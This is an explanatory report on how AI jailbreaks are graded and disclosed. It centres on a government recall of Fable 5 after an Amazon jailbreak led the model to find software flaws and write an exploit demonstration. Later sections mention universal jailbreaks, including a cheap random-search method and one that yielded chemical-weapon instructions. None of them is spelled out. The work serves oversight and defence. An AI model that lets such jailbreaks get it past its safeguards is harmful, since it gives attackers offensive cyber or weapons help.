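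The order followed the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In a statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

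If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to expected harm. It raised *g*, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, but only for a task where *c*, the chance of success with the model's full help, was no higher than *b*, the chance without it. But Anthropic published no success rates for the comparison, so the weaker models may have found the flaws less reliably. A narrow finding can also be the first sign of a broader weakness. No broader weakness had been found by the end of June, and FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 either.

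The government published little of its reasoning. CyberScoop reports that the Amazon findings had alarmed the administration. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would then return to general release. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls were imposed, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in the blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The two sides may therefore have disagreed more about whether the jailbreak needed fixing than about what the model had done.

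Few outsiders had seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She is an independent expert, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards as they were before and after the fix. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

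On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained its new classifier, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. But it argued that a narrow jailbreak is a poor reason to recall a model, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to some, and the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. This argument depends on being able to distinguish narrow jailbreaks from serious ones, and Anthropic began drafting a scale for doing so with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

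### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
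| Capability gain | existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | the method works on only a single vulnerability | the method works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | the method works on the first or second try |
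| Discoverability | finding the method takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | the method is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is a rough version of uplift over alternatives. It concerns skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain is lower if only a few of a jailbreak's many outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out. Breadth matters partly because a multi-step attack is easier to complete with one method that covers every step.

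A capability gain of zero ends the scoring, and the finding is CJS-0 whatever the other axes would have added. Otherwise the sum sets a floor. Graders may raise the final level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it:

- A single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
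- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another open finding.

The examples published with the draft range from CJS-0, for a database attack that appears in common tutorials, to CJS-4, for a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. Mitchell (2026) describes both in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

Another example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. The same output from a model jailbroken today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The floor rule doesn't prevent this drop, since a new assessment measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of that assessment.

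The Amazon finding would score zero or close to it by this standard if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic similarly intends its classifiers to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and they block many easier cases only as a safety margin. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak falls within that margin.

The moving baseline also means that a rival's weak safeguards can lower a jailbreak's rating, because they put the same help within attackers' reach. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for two leading models at an average cost of under $300 each. The draft compares a jailbreak with the tools an attacker already has, and it is unclear whether those tools should include a rival model that can be jailbroken cheaply.

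### Lessons from software flaws

The CJS scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* explains that Log4Shell has a base score of 10.0 because an attacker can exploit it over a network, with little difficulty and no special privileges. The base score describes the flaw itself, so it stays at 10.0 even though every scanner can now find Log4Shell. The CJS rating depends on what the AI model adds, so it is better suited to estimating misuse risk.

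A flaw's severity is a poor guide to how much a model's answer about it would help an attacker, because the answer may be only a first step towards an attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026) therefore scores answers by how far they would take an attacker from a raw vulnerability to a working exploit. An answer at its level 3 gives the attacker a general, reusable way to exploit a flaw but doesn't achieve the final goal, such as stealing data.

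The two scales also differ in how their scores are set. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons of the groups to put them in order. They then asked experts where the boundaries between severity levels should fall, and assigned scores. The order therefore reflects judgements about whole combinations. The CJS draft adds up four separate judgements, which is simpler but assumes that the axes don't interact.

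Even a carefully built severity score can be a bad way to set priorities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity did no better than picking them at random. Many severe flaws are never used in an attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since told federal agencies to replace CVSS-based deadlines with a decision tree based partly on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether they can automate the attack.

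Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be more useful than a severity level for calculating expected harm. But EPSS is trained on attack data from many security companies, and usually only the developer of a commercial AI model can see who is using a jailbreak.

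Resilient Cyber also argues that a severity rating should depend on where the model is used, and the CJS draft has no axis for this. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions.

### Adding up ranks

Adding scores makes sense if each point, on any axis, multiplies the risk by the same factor. If each point tripled the risk, a jailbreak that scored three points higher in total would be 27 times as risky. But the draft doesn't specify how a point on one axis compares with a point on another, so two jailbreaks with equal totals can carry very different risks. The figures in the next table are made up.

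| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 |
| **Total score** | **6** | **6** |
| Attempts per year that use it | 5 | 2,000 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 20 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $100,000 |
| **Added harm per year** | **$50 million** | **$200,000** |

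Jailbreak A gives expert help to a few capable groups, while jailbreak B gives a little help to thousands of novices. A does 250 times as much harm, but both get the same level wherever the boundaries between levels are set. A grader could use discretion to give A a higher level, but would then need the estimate of harm that the scale is supposed to replace.

CJS levels don't convert into probabilities. Each level is "several times" as serious as the last, so a CJS-4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 125 times as serious if it means five. Without a fixed ratio, nobody can enter a CJS level into a risk model or work out how many medium jailbreaks equal one critical one.

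A method that needs many retries scores low for ease of weaponization, even though an attacker who automates them spends hardly any human effort. Graders should therefore judge the human effort that remains after automation.

The scale can still be useful for triage, since a developer with 50 new reports needs only a rough order to decide which to look at first. Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity level. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

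### Who grades the jailbreak

The capability-gain score matters most, because a zero ends the assessment, and the developer usually assigns it. In June, while its two newest models were off the market, Anthropic ran the comparison that made the Amazon finding look harmless. The comparison may well be correct, but a government would have good reason to want someone else to repeat it. The floor rule offers little protection, since it stops a grader from lowering the total afterwards but not from scoring the axes too low at the start.

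Anthropic judges submissions to its older bounty programme on weapons-related jailbreaks using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion", according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstood testing. Rubrics also differ, so a finding that one developer puts in its top class may hardly interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overrules the expert, they say, its leadership should have to sign off and the case should appear in public statistics.

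A common scale would help with the differences between companies. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, so the main advance may be that rival developers are now discussing one system.

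Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will struggle for credibility, as would one maintained by software vendors. It would prefer the scale to be run by a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws in general. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but the objection to company ownership applies whichever body takes over.

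### Jailbreaks that never reach the developer

Developers can only grade the jailbreaks they know about, and many researchers have no good way to report one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead points users to feedback buttons in its products, where they can flag a bad answer but can't explain how they got it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

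OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons both require researchers to apply and to sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Some researchers refuse to sign, and either stay silent or publish their jailbreaks on social media before anyone can fix them. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 does not pay researchers, but it requires no such agreement and lets them inform other developers.

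Unreported jailbreaks can distort a risk estimate badly. In the earlier made-up example, people found two universal jailbreaks a month and the developer blocked each one after a fifth of a month. Suppose instead that one of the two stays private and works for six months. The average number working at any time is then:

jailbreaks the developer knows about = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

all working jailbreaks = 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 6 = 6.2

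The developer would estimate from its own records that there is an 18% chance that at least one jailbreak works on a given day, but the true chance is over 99%. Blocking reported jailbreaks faster would hardly change this, while persuading the second finder to report jailbreaks too would reduce the average number of working jailbreaks to 0.4.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, grade them, and alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Researchers could publish after a limited period for repairs. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done this for software since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends CERT/CC reports about AI. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system. Still, a clearinghouse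 would also provide a count of jailbreaks across developers and the time each took to fix, which risk estimates lack.

Publishing details of a weakness can also help people exploit it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends asking whether a disclosure only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Overall results and broad categories of attack are usually safer to publish than full prompts. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because their developers can't fix every copy.

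### Release thresholds

Severity ratings apply to jailbreaks that someone has already found. Before release, developers rely on their safety frameworks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes the pattern these frameworks share. The developer names the main risks, defines capability thresholds for each, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. Ease of elicitation matters both when testers look for a capability and when the developer judges whether its safeguards are strong enough.

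The thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes such *capability thresholds* from *risk thresholds*, which quantify an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are capability thresholds. None of them sets a minimum number of hours for a jailbreak or a maximum share of attackers who may succeed. Anthropic's forecast that effective public jailbreaks would work on at most one day in every five to ten does quantify ease of elicitation, but a forecast becomes a release limit only if the developer also commits to act when jailbreaks exceed it.

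In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already recommended in 2023 that developers fix risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each, and be ready to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. The American standards agency NIST has also drafted guidance on managing misuse risk, and the Frontier Model Forum commented on it in September 2024.

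A numerical limit on ease is simple to derive once a developer has chosen how much harm it will accept:

highest acceptable g = accepted harm per year ÷ (attempts per year × (c − b) × damage per success)

With the ferry case's figures (200 attempts, a gain of 4 percentage points and $2 million per success), a developer that accepts $2 million of added harm a year can let at most 12.5% of attackers get past the safeguards. But if experts can only say that there are between 60 and 600 attempts, the limit could be anywhere from 42% (for 60 attempts) to 4% (for 600). A cautious developer would have to use 4% and show with a red team that safeguards stop 96% of attackers.

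Deciding how much harm to accept is even harder, because it means choosing what risks other people should bear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit require public discussion, and treats the choice of baseline as an open question. In cybersecurity that baseline keeps changing, because defenders patch old flaws, attackers find new ones, and a capability that is advanced today may soon be routine.

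Governments may increasingly measure safeguards themselves. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them. This would let a government find a jailbreak like Amazon's before release, when fixing it wouldn't require cutting off customers. The government would still need to decide how serious the jailbreak was.

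A developer could also commit to particular defences instead of a probability. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a minimum standard that FAR.AI published with its leaderboard, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. An auditor can check far more easily whether a developer runs a classifier than whether *g* is below 4%. But a developer could install every required defence and still have a model that an expert can jailbreak in an afternoon.
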